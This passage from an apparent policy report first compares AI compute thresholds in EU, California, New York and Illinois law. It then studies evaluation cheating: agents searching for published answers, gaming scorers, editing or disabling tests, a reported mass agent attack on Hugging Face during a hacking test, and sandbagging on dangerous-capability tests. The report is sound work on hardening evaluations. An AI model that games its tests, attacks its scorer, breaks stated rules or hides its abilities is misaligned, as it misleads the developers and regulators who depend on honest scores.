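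Mistakes can be larger for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the smaller parameter count gives an estimate of $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the larger one gives $6 \times 10^{25}$. Only the first estimate is close to the number of operations the computers performed, and it puts the model below the EU's threshold.

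### The rules in late 2026

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations has "high impact capabilities". Unless the provider successfully contests this, it must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The three American states with similar laws set the threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test for the heavier duties.

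| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | Above $10^{25}$ floating-point operations | Above $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| Test for the heavier duties | None besides the compute line, but the Commission can designate models below it | Developer and affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same as California | Same as California |
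| Application | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | In stages from 2027 |
| Revision | Commission can change the line itself | Yearly advice to the legislature, due from January 2027 | Yearly advice from 2028 | Yearly advice from 2029 |

New York's rule changed most during 2026. The law the governor signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from them, meaning smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million (JD Supra, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*). On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) that removed the cost test and the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

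Removing the cost test probably made the threshold more stable. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second per chip, $10^{26}$ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. That costs $139 million at $2 an hour but $69 million at $1, so falling prices would have taken equally large models out of the law's scope.

By July 2026 Illinois had enacted a similar law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version engrossed before enactment, has the same compute threshold and counting rule, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the final law includes the $500 million test. Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits (see the later section on auditing). The EU amended its AI Act in July, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the changes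 did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

The revenue test also has gaps. A laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors, spend $500 million of it on training and sell nothing. New York would require it, as a frontier developer, to publish basic facts about its model and report critical safety incidents. But it would not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, because those duties apply only to "large" frontier developers. The original New York law would have counted this laboratory as large because it defined large developers by their spending on compute. The extra duties also reach a fast-growing company late, since only the previous calendar year's revenue counts. A company can't avoid the test by splitting into subsidiaries, because affiliates under common control count together.

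### How capability grows outside the count

A developer can make a model more capable in many ways, and the laws count some of them.

| Route to more capability | EU | The three states |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counted | Not named |
| Distilling a larger model | Generating the training data counts; the Act does not mention the larger model's own training | Not named, since New York dropped its clause |
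| Building on another firm's model | New duties if the added compute exceeds a third of the original's | The model's whole history counts, but the firm may not qualify as its developer |
| More computation at use | Not counted | Not counted |
| Better algorithms and data | Not counted | Not counted |

The rule in the first row closes an easy loophole. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as parts of the total. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by stopping at $9.9 \times 10^{25}$ operations, calling the model finished and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

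Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. Recital 111 of the EU's Act includes generating it in training compute. The state laws don't mention it, but their lists only say what the total must include, so a regulator could argue that it counts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion synthetic tokens takes about $4.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations. Generating those tokens with the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, at about two operations per parameter per token, takes another $8.1 \times 10^{23}$. Counting both multiplies the total by 18, but the result is still less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, even though the small model may have learned a good deal from a teacher that took $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. New York's old clause could have missed the small model too, because at $2 per chip-hour the whole project would cost only about $1.2 million.

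The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a modifier takes on a provider's duties if it adds more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If it can't find out or estimate the original's total, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of $10^{25}$ instead. Suppose a start-up takes an open model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and adds $2 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning. A new model trained with that much compute would be at twice the EU's threshold, but the start-up would have to add more than $10^{26}$ to count as a provider. If it couldn't find out or estimate the original's total, its threshold would be 30 times lower.

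New York's law has a similar result, though its wording is different. The start-up's model is a frontier model because its total of $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ includes the original training run. But the New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up used only a fifth of the required amount. Read literally, the law covers the model but not the company that made it more capable, though a court might read it differently.

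Training compute totals exclude the compute used to run a model, which can also improve its results. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 20% of attempts. A user who runs ten independent attempts and can recognise a success has an 89% chance of getting at least one. The gain is usually smaller in practice because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, but it requires no further training. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers has a similar effect.

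Better algorithms and data are the hardest way around a compute threshold to address with a counting rule, because they reduce the number of operations that a given ability requires. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, matching a three-year-old model trained with $10^{25}$ operations would take about $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Epoch's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the three-year reduction could be anywhere from a factor of about 6 to about 150.

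### Deliberate avoidance and ordinary progress

These routes weaken a compute threshold whether or not the developer means to avoid it, but intent matters when choosing a remedy. A penalty for artificial arrangements may deter a company that splits one training run into two on paper, but it won't affect a company that has found a way to train with less compute. The test for telling them apart is whether the developer would have made the same choice without the threshold.

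GPT-5 looks like a case of ordinary progress rather than gaming. Epoch concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. Epoch had to infer both totals because OpenAI published neither. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, which is the reinforcement learning and other work that follows the initial training on text, because it was bringing larger improvements for the same compute. OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to choose the cheaper method, and it released GPT-5 in August 2025, before any of the three state laws had been signed.

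Nvidia's response to US export controls is the clearest example of a company designing a product to stay below a compute-related threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 exchanged data at 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400. This was legal, and Nvidia was open about it. A year later the government dropped the data-rate criterion and set limits on processing performance instead.

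No well-known equivalent exists for a training run. This is only weak evidence that developers don't do it, because the laws are new and companies seldom publish their compute totals. An outsider would also struggle to tell a run that stopped at $9.8 \times 10^{25}$ for legal reasons from one that stopped because the money ran out.

### Looking for a cluster below the line

Economists can detect avoidance of a threshold without proving that any particular person avoided it. If people can control a number and gain by keeping it below a threshold, unusually many cases will fall just below it and unusually few just above. In France, for instance, several labour regulations apply to firms with 50 or more employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49.

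Henrik Kleven's 2016 review of such studies distinguishes kinks, where the burden on each extra unit rises past a threshold, from notches, where crossing the threshold brings a whole new burden at once. A higher tax rate that applies only to income above a limit creates a kink. Compute thresholds are notches, because exceeding one by a single operation triggers every duty attached to it. To measure the response, economists fit a smooth curve to the distribution away from the threshold, extend it across the region around the threshold, and compare it with the actual numbers. Most of the missing cases should come from just above the threshold, because a developer planning $1.05 \times 10^{26}$ operations gives up little by trimming the run to stay under $10^{26}$, while one planning $5 \times 10^{26}$ would have to give up four-fifths of its training.

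Justin McCrary's density test, published in 2008, checks for a sudden break at the cut-off. It estimates the density of cases on each side separately and takes the difference of the logarithms:

$$\hat\theta = \ln \hat f^{+} - \ln \hat f^{-}$$

Here $\hat f^{+}$ is the density just above the line and $\hat f^{-}$ the density just below. Without manipulation, $\hat\theta$ should be near zero. If about $m$ cases lie within the test's window on each side, McCrary's formula gives a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{9.6/m}$. With 1,000 cases per side, the test can detect a difference of about 20%. With ten per side, the density below the line would have to be nearly seven times the density above it for the test to detect a difference. The formula is also unreliable for such small samples.

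There are too few frontier models to reliably show whether developers cluster just below a compute threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Only some of those will be near the threshold. Outsiders also have to estimate most models' training compute, and a twofold error can put a model on the wrong side of the threshold and blur any cluster. A regulator that suspects avoidance would learn more from one company's records, such as a training plan that was cut by 10% after a meeting with lawyers.

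### Is compute a good enough proxy?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend training compute as an initial filter. They argue that it tracks capability, that developers can calculate it easily and in advance, and that outsiders can check it against records of the hardware. They also consider it hard to game, because a developer that cuts compute usually loses capability too. They think crossing the threshold should lead to closer scrutiny, and that the results of that scrutiny, rather than compute itself, should determine what safeguards the model needs.

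Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She points out that Falcon 180B, released in 2023, did worse on standard tests than the much smaller Llama 3 8B, released in 2024. By the formula above, Falcon took about $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train and Llama about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$, roughly a fifth as many. Hooker adds that scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict how well a model will guess the next word much more reliably than they predict particular abilities, including dangerous ones.

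Her example is strong evidence against leaving a line where it is for years, but weaker evidence against using compute to compare models from the same year, when developers have similar methods available. The two sides differ mainly over how much harm a model below the line can do. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in the largest models and reaches models trained with a tenth of the compute about two years later, as an eight-month halving time roughly implies. A filter then gives the regulator about two years' warning, which is useful only if the regulator spends that time preparing for models below the line to gain the same ability, rather than assuming they will remain safe.

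Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos (2025) accept compute thresholds but treat four techniques as possible legal loopholes: fine-tuning, reusing a model, expanding a smaller model into a larger one, and using extra computation when the model runs. Counting computation more broadly can deal with much of the first three, but the fourth is harder to deal with because the amount of computation used to run a model depends on customers and can change after release.

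### Comparing the remedies

Broad counting rules are the easiest remedy to adopt, and developers can predict how they will apply. The states could follow the EU by explicitly counting the compute used to generate synthetic data. New York could also make clear that a company must count the compute used to train any model it builds on, perhaps with an exemption for minor changes so that small businesses don't become frontier developers by fine-tuning an open model. These rules depend on records that a company may not have, such as how much compute a supplier used to generate purchased data. They also don't account for better algorithms, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute.

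Designation powers can cover any route, because the regulator looks at the model itself. The Commission can designate a model below $10^{25}$ using criteria such as its number of users and access to tools, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. None of the state laws' definitions provides for this, so a model below $10^{26}$ stays outside them however capable it is. But designation depends on someone noticing the model, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to report that its model is unusually capable. An expert panel can alert the Commission, and The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel's 60 members have held their first meeting. However, the Commission made work on the systemic-risk criteria a low priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis'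 *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

Capability triggers are closer to the target property than compute thresholds are. A law could impose duties on any model that completes a given share of hacking tasks, regardless of how it was trained. But the result arrives only after training, and developers have an incentive to score low. Someone must also decide which models to test. Current laws combine the two approaches. New York, for example, uses compute and revenue to identify large developers, then requires them to define their own capability thresholds. This order is sensible, but it lets developers choose the second threshold.

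Of these remedies, only periodic revision keeps the threshold up to date. The EU's power to revise is the strongest on paper, because the Commission can change the number without a new Act. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass $10^{25}$ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. California's legislators considered letting the attorney general adjust who the law covers but removed that power from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2025). The state's technology department can now only recommend changes.

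Revising a threshold can also be a way to weaken it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Having many models above the threshold is a reason to simplify the duties, but it doesn't show that those models have become harmless. Better post-training and more inference compute can make a model of a given size more dangerous than it was when legislators set the threshold. Before raising a threshold, a regulator should test some of the models that would fall below the new one, and keep the power to designate any that do badly.

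## Keeping the tested agent away from answers and the scorer

A regulator that tests models near a compute threshold needs scores it can trust. This became harder once developers gave models tools. A model that can only write text might remember an answer from training or fool a judge, but it can't open the answer file. An agent with a command line can read files, run programs and contact other computers. Unless the tester keeps the answers and the scorer out of reach, the agent can read or change them.

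### Looked-up answers and fooled graders

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, searched its own test logs for cheating. Language models flagged suspicious transcripts, and people checked every apparent success. CAISI's *Background* to the findings counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt didn't forbid it.

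Some of the cases were solution contamination. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software packages. Cybench is a set of hacking-competition challenges in which the agent has to find a secret string called a flag. Competitors have posted many solutions online, and GPT-5 solved three challenges by looking up the flag or a walkthrough, while o3 solved one. In SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real open-source software, o3 read a newer version of the code on two of 498 tasks.

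In other cases, agents gamed the grader. CVE-Bench asks an agent to attack a server through a particular vulnerability, but the scorer checked only for the result, such as a server that had stopped responding. Several models produced the result in some other way, and a few of the 15 tasks had gaps that more than one model found. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed five tasks with changes that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the fault. In one, it switched off the failing check.

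Contamination and grader gaming need different remedies. Removing every answer from the internet would not have prevented grader gaming on CVE-Bench. Even a perfect scorer would have accepted a correct repair that o3 had looked up.

CAISI cautions that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, while attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. Five models edited test files on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the scorer restores those files before grading. Failed attempts are still worth counting because they show which protections a test depends on. CAISI's tool may have missed some successes.

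### An audit of 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode found far more cheating when they tested newer models on part of Cybench. They gave 22 models from seven providers 23 medium-difficulty challenges under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The agents could run commands and search the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every transcript, a program searched for telltale commands and search terms, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. The results exclude 23 runs in which one model did almost nothing.

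With no rule against cheating, the agents passed 41.5% of their runs on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Agents cheated in 78 of the 210 passing runs, and 21 of the 22 models tried to cheat at least once. In nearly every case, the agent searched the web for a published solution.

The honest solve rate of 26.1% is more like a lower limit on the agents' ability than an estimate of it, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges, eight without cheating. When told not to cheat, it passed 20, all honestly. With the same instruction, GPT-5.4's honest passes rose from two to nine. Underestimating ability matters most for a gate that requires a low score, because counting every cheated pass as a failure could make an agent that is good at hacking look harmless.

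The study has some weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 judged itself along with the other tested models, and the researchers did not measure its accuracy separately before the audit. Each model tried each challenge only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges by chance.

### What an attacker could score

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how high an agent could score on popular benchmarks without doing the work. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent map how a benchmark scores submissions, look for eight kinds of flaw and build an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a tested model. The exploits earned nearly full marks on nine of ten benchmarks without solving a single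 task. BenchJack reported 219 flaws, though some were minor or could not be exploited on their own.

The team at the University of California, Berkeley had already audited eight benchmarks with similar results. The scores were about 100% on six, 98% on the seventh and 73% on the last (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

These figures show what an attacker could achieve, not how often ordinary agents cheat. Most of the flaws affected either one task or a whole benchmark, and those that affected a whole benchmark did nearly all the damage. Many came from letting the agent and the scorer share an environment, or from relying on output that the agent could influence. SWE-bench Verified restores its known test files, so the edits in CAISI's logs failed, but it accepted test results from a container that the submission could alter.

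Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks, which stopped almost all the original exploits from working. But when they ran BenchJack on the patched versions, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them, though a different attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed. The other benchmarks probably need redesigning, because patches do little good while the agent can still alter the scoring process.

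### Answers left out as bait

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when a chance to cheat is easy to find. In most of its ten categories, the task implies that the agent should work honestly, but a planted clue points to an answer or to forbidden help. In one, a manager is assessing the agent's ability to design proteins, and an old log shows where a colleague's submission is. The agent cheats if it opens the submission, but not if it only notices the log. One category instead measures how far a user's views shift the agent's estimates.

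Average scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In one protein run, after seven of its designs were rejected, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at the colleague's work, then read it in its next command.

These agents had an unusually strong incentive to cheat because some of the tasks cannot be passed honestly. The program that checks a jigsaw count rejects the true number of pieces, and the checker for the writing task accepts only near-copies of another candidate's text. So 78% is not an estimate of how many of Grok's ordinary results are false. Phan and colleagues also point out that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they planted.

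### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Successes that people had confirmed | Three for GPT-5, one for o3 |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, Cybench | Passes with any sign of cheating | 37.1% of passes |
| Wang and colleagues, ten benchmarks | The score a purpose-built exploit could reach | Near 100% on nine |
| Phan and colleagues, ten categories | Mostly attempts to use planted or forbidden help | 11% to 78% |

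Even on Cybench alone, the cheating rates are more than a hundredfold apart. Kouremetis and colleagues put CAISI's rate at about 0.3% of logs and cite another study that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. They gave their agents web search tools and, in the first condition, no rule against using them. They also counted any search that named the competition as cheating, even if it found no solution, and tuned their keyword program to miss as little as possible. CAISI counted only confirmed successes, and its models were older. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributed without running both detectors on the same transcripts.

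Cheating rates also vary by task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite METR figures that show cheating in 0.7% of runs on METR's general tasks but in over 30% on a set of research engineering tasks. Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on some of the engineering tasks where the model could see the scoring function.

The harness can matter just as much. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of CheatBench's tasks in its developer's harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one, while GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%. A published rate is a poor guide to how the same model will behave in another gate. Cheating is still widespread enough to plan for, since the UK AI Security Institute saw attempts to cheat from every model it tested (see the later section on auditing test runs).

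### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a test of hacking ability at OpenAI turned into a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, who spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, concluded that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions. Both reports connect the attack with tasks that were impossible or that no model had solved. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up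 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents already had the flag they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores. Agents can therefore attack a scorer even when they have nothing to gain, because they act on what they believe about it.

### Hardening a test, step by step

The easiest protection is to remove leftover answers. The tester searches the agent's workspace for reference solutions, earlier agents' submissions, configuration files that contain answers, and version history from after the task's starting point. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench flag left in a configuration file. Deleting the whole version history makes the task somewhat less realistic, because engineers read old changes to learn why code is written as it is. Deleting only the history after the task's starting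 point keeps most of that information.

Testers can't control what answers are on the internet, so the next step is to restrict network access. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the centre's move to run coding tests fully offline and let agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. Its agents had also used the internet legitimately, for example to read documentation. Real attackers have the whole internet, so an offline test may underestimate a dangerous ability and produce a false pass. Any service that stays open needs its own security review. OpenAI's agents misused an internal package service that many runs shared. Giving each run a separate copy makes it harder for agents to find one another.

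Scoring should take place on a fresh machine that the agent never touches and that has its own tests and scorer. When the agent finishes, the tester copies only the requested files to that machine. The submitted code still has to run there, so the program that decides between pass and fail should run separately and compare the outputs itself. Copying only the requested files discards everything else the agent did, so an honest repair that needs a newer package will fail unless the task explains in advance how to declare it.

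Hidden tests catch code that handles only the cases the agent can see. CAISI suggests holding back tests that check different values from the visible ones. Hiding every test makes the task less realistic, because programmers at work can usually run their tests. An honest agent may also fail because it gave a function a different name from the one the tests expect. Showing the agent some of the tests avoids most of these problems. An agent that passes many more of the visible tests than the hidden ones deserves a closer look.

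Randomising a task's details removes shortcuts that depend on those details staying the same. For example, shuffling a dataset's variables for each run would have exposed the code described earlier that relied on their order. A tester can also vary input values, file names and the order of tasks. But some versions will be harder than others, which makes scores noisier, and random combinations may not resemble anything a user would ask for.

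Someone should then attack the test before its results count. Empty submissions and an agent that does nothing should score zero. A strong agent can then try to get the highest score it can without doing the task. This should happen inside a sealed environment, because it invites the same behaviour that got out of control in July. The agent has to attack again after every fix, because most of the Berkeley patches stopped little beyond the original exploit. Fixes can also break tasks, so the tester should confirm that a known honest solution still passes. This limits the test to problems somebody has already solved, which is a real drawback when the aim is to find out whether a model can go further than people have.

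A new model is as good a reason as a revised test to repeat the attack. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of CheatBench's planted clues than newer agents did, and acted on fewer of those they found, so a test that resisted last year's models may not resist current ones. Each revision of the test makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the tester reruns a few older models on the new version.

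### Feedback that the agent cannot steer

A developer can't always put the scorer completely out of the agent's reach, especially during training. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method for such cases called decoupled approval. Normally an agent receives a score for the action it takes, so tampering with the score earns it a reward. Under decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently. It carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other.

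Suppose an agent is equally likely to work honestly, which deserves 1 point, or to tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives. With ordinary feedback, honest work earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to half of all scores, regardless of which action the supervisor is judging. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours honest work.

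The method fails if tampering can raise the scores of some actions more than others, or if the proposed action itself misleads the supervisor. The supervisor also has to judge actions that nobody has carried out, which is difficult when a task takes hundreds of steps. For a test with a single final score, scoring on a clean copy is a simpler way to keep the agent's actions from affecting the scorer.

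### What instructions achieve

Telling an agent not to cheat takes almost no effort. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the standard instruction was to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the flag or read it from the test's own files. The strictest version added a detailed list of forbidden actions and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure.

| | No rule | Standard rule | Strictest rule |
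|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an attempt to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Under the standard rule, honest passes replaced most of the cheated ones. But eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the strictest rule. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while runs in which agents looked for answers in the test's own files and systems rose from 15 to 20. An agent may learn where to look from a rule that lists forbidden files, though the study didn't test this.

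A few models cheated more after being told not to, but the evidence that rules backfire is weak. Gemini 3 Flash tried to cheat on seven challenges with no rule and 16 under the standard rule, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Under the strictest rule, it made no attempts. In CheatBench, a reminder to do its own work cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating score from 47.4% to 4.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 74.9% to 79.6%. That rise came entirely from one category, preparing documents for clients, and the combined score across the other categories fell. A plain "Don't cheat!" lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's overall score to 58.9%.

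Strict wording can also discourage legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8's honest passes dropped from 20 under the standard rule to 14 under the strictest. That is more than the usual variation between runs, but a drop this large in one of 22 models could still be chance. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that developers have made models "extremely rabid instruction followers", which can have unintended consequences when instructions are imprecise.

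Telling the agent not to cheat also affects what the test measures. Phan and colleagues warn that explicit prohibitions may lead testers to underestimate cheating in ordinary use, where people rarely say they expect honest work. A gate for hacking ability can use a strict rule against cheating, since cheating only obscures the agent's ability, but a gate for honesty should also test the agent without that rule.

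### Do unclear rules explain the cheating?

Some of the behaviour may be a misunderstanding. In the runs without a rule, Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents a search tool and no reason to think they shouldn't use it to look for solutions. CAISI found that it had never told models in its prompts not to look up Cybench walkthroughs. A person given a search engine and told to find a flag might well have done the same.

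Phan and colleagues tested the effect of prompt wording in a chess experiment where the agent could get help from a chess engine. The original prompt described the test as a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, which no agent could do through its own play. When they changed this to a measure of its chess ability with other players, GPT-6 Astra's rate of engine use fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, over 20 games in each condition. The new wording both clarified what was being tested and removed an impossible goal, so the agents may have used the engine under the original prompt because they misunderstood what was allowed or because they couldn't win honestly.

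Misunderstanding can't explain every case. Claude Opus 5 had just written that it should not read its colleague's work, and in seven runs under the strictest Cybench rule the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it. CheatBench's agents cheated in 74.6% of the episodes in which they said they suspected a test of their honesty, compared with 62.3% of the others. That difference doesn't show that suspicion encourages cheating, because an agent usually has to find the bait before it can suspect it.

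Clear rules at least prevent an agent's cheating from being explained as a misunderstanding. CAISI recommends stating all the rules the tester will enforce and no others. Its old CVE-Bench prompt forbade looking up additional details of the vulnerability, although CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code, as human researchers do. Under the new prompt, the agent may download the source code but may not look up analyses of the vulnerability, and causing the required effect without using that vulnerability counts as failure. CAISI found that clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from its transcript reviewer.

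The rules should also cover what an agent may do when it is stuck. OpenAI lists difficult tasks without a safe exit among the causes of the July incident. A prompt can let the agent report that a task seems impossible and stop. Testers should check those reports, because some of the tasks in July were impossible.

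## Checking a reassuringly low score

An agent that gives up on a hacking task scores zero whether the task was impossible, the agent lacked the skill, or the agent held back. A dangerous-capability gate passes models that score low, so every failure counts in the model's favour, and the developer has to show that the agent failed because it lacked the skill.

### What fifty failures establish

Suppose a model makes 50 independent attempts at a hacking task and none succeeds. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of succeeding, the chance of no successes is $(1-p)^{50}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 6%. For $n$ straight failures the bound is roughly $3/n$, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 failures and a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

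Even a correct bound can allow a dangerous success rate. An attacker who succeeds 5.8% of the time, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has better than even odds of success within 12 tries and a 95% chance within 50. The bound is also valid only if the test attempts are independent. If the tester ran five tasks ten times each, and the model either can or can't do each task, the 50 failures count as only five observations and the bound rises to 45%.

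The bound also applies only to the effort and conditions of the test. Let $p$ now be the success rate at full effort, and let $s$ be the share of those successes that the test would actually produce and record. Then

$$p \leq \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

A scorer that misses one success in five makes $s$ 0.8 and raises the bound for 50 failures to 7.3%. If weak tools or deliberate underperformance reduce $s$ to 0.1, the bound is 58%. Once $s$ drops below about 0.06, the 50 failures are compatible with a model that would succeed every time. Running more attempts shrinks the numerator but does not change $s$, so the tester needs other evidence that the model was performing at its best.

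### Why a model might fail

| Cause of a low score | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Real inability | The score stays low with better tools, more time and training on the task; attempts stall at the same missing skill |
| Weak elicitation | The score rises with a better prompt, tool or time limit; transcripts stop at the limit |
| Refusal | The model declines or gives vague help; a version trained not to refuse scores higher |
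| Broken tasks | A known correct solution fails too; every model scores zero |
| Developer choices | The tested version, tools or settings are weaker than those customers get |
| Sandbagging by the model | The score changes with signs of a test that don't affect difficulty; one worked example restores more ability than it could teach |

Several causes can lower a score at once, so fixing one doesn't rule out the others. For example, a model may refuse half the tasks and run out of time on the rest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a test of covert influence campaigns that used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide the model's ability.

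A developer can get a misleadingly low score without intending to. A team that tests at a low reasoning setting to save money gets a low score, and may later forget that the setting was the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots performance against reasoning effort instead of giving one figure, which makes it harder to pick a setting that produces a reassuring score. If such a curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, the last point is not the model's limit.

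A claim that a model can't do something is easier to believe when the tester can name the skill it lacks. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, partly because the model still had several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below that threshold. An outside expert can examine such a weakness and judge whether a real weapons project would need the missing skill, which is much harder to do with only a percentage score.

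### From prompted sandbagging to the auditing game

In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could be instructed or trained to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) says that either the model or its handlers could shape the scores in that work. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites another 2024 study, by Meinke and colleagues, in which some models strategically underperformed without being told to.

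Psychologists detect faked memory loss by looking for scores below chance, and *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this test on models. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. Luck would produce a score of 10 less than once in a thousand times, so a person who scores 10 probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small models to underperform, they favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. A model that always picks the second option scores about 25%, the same as an honest guesser. A lopsided pattern of positions is a clue, though *Option-Order Randomisation* warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate an ordinary pattern.

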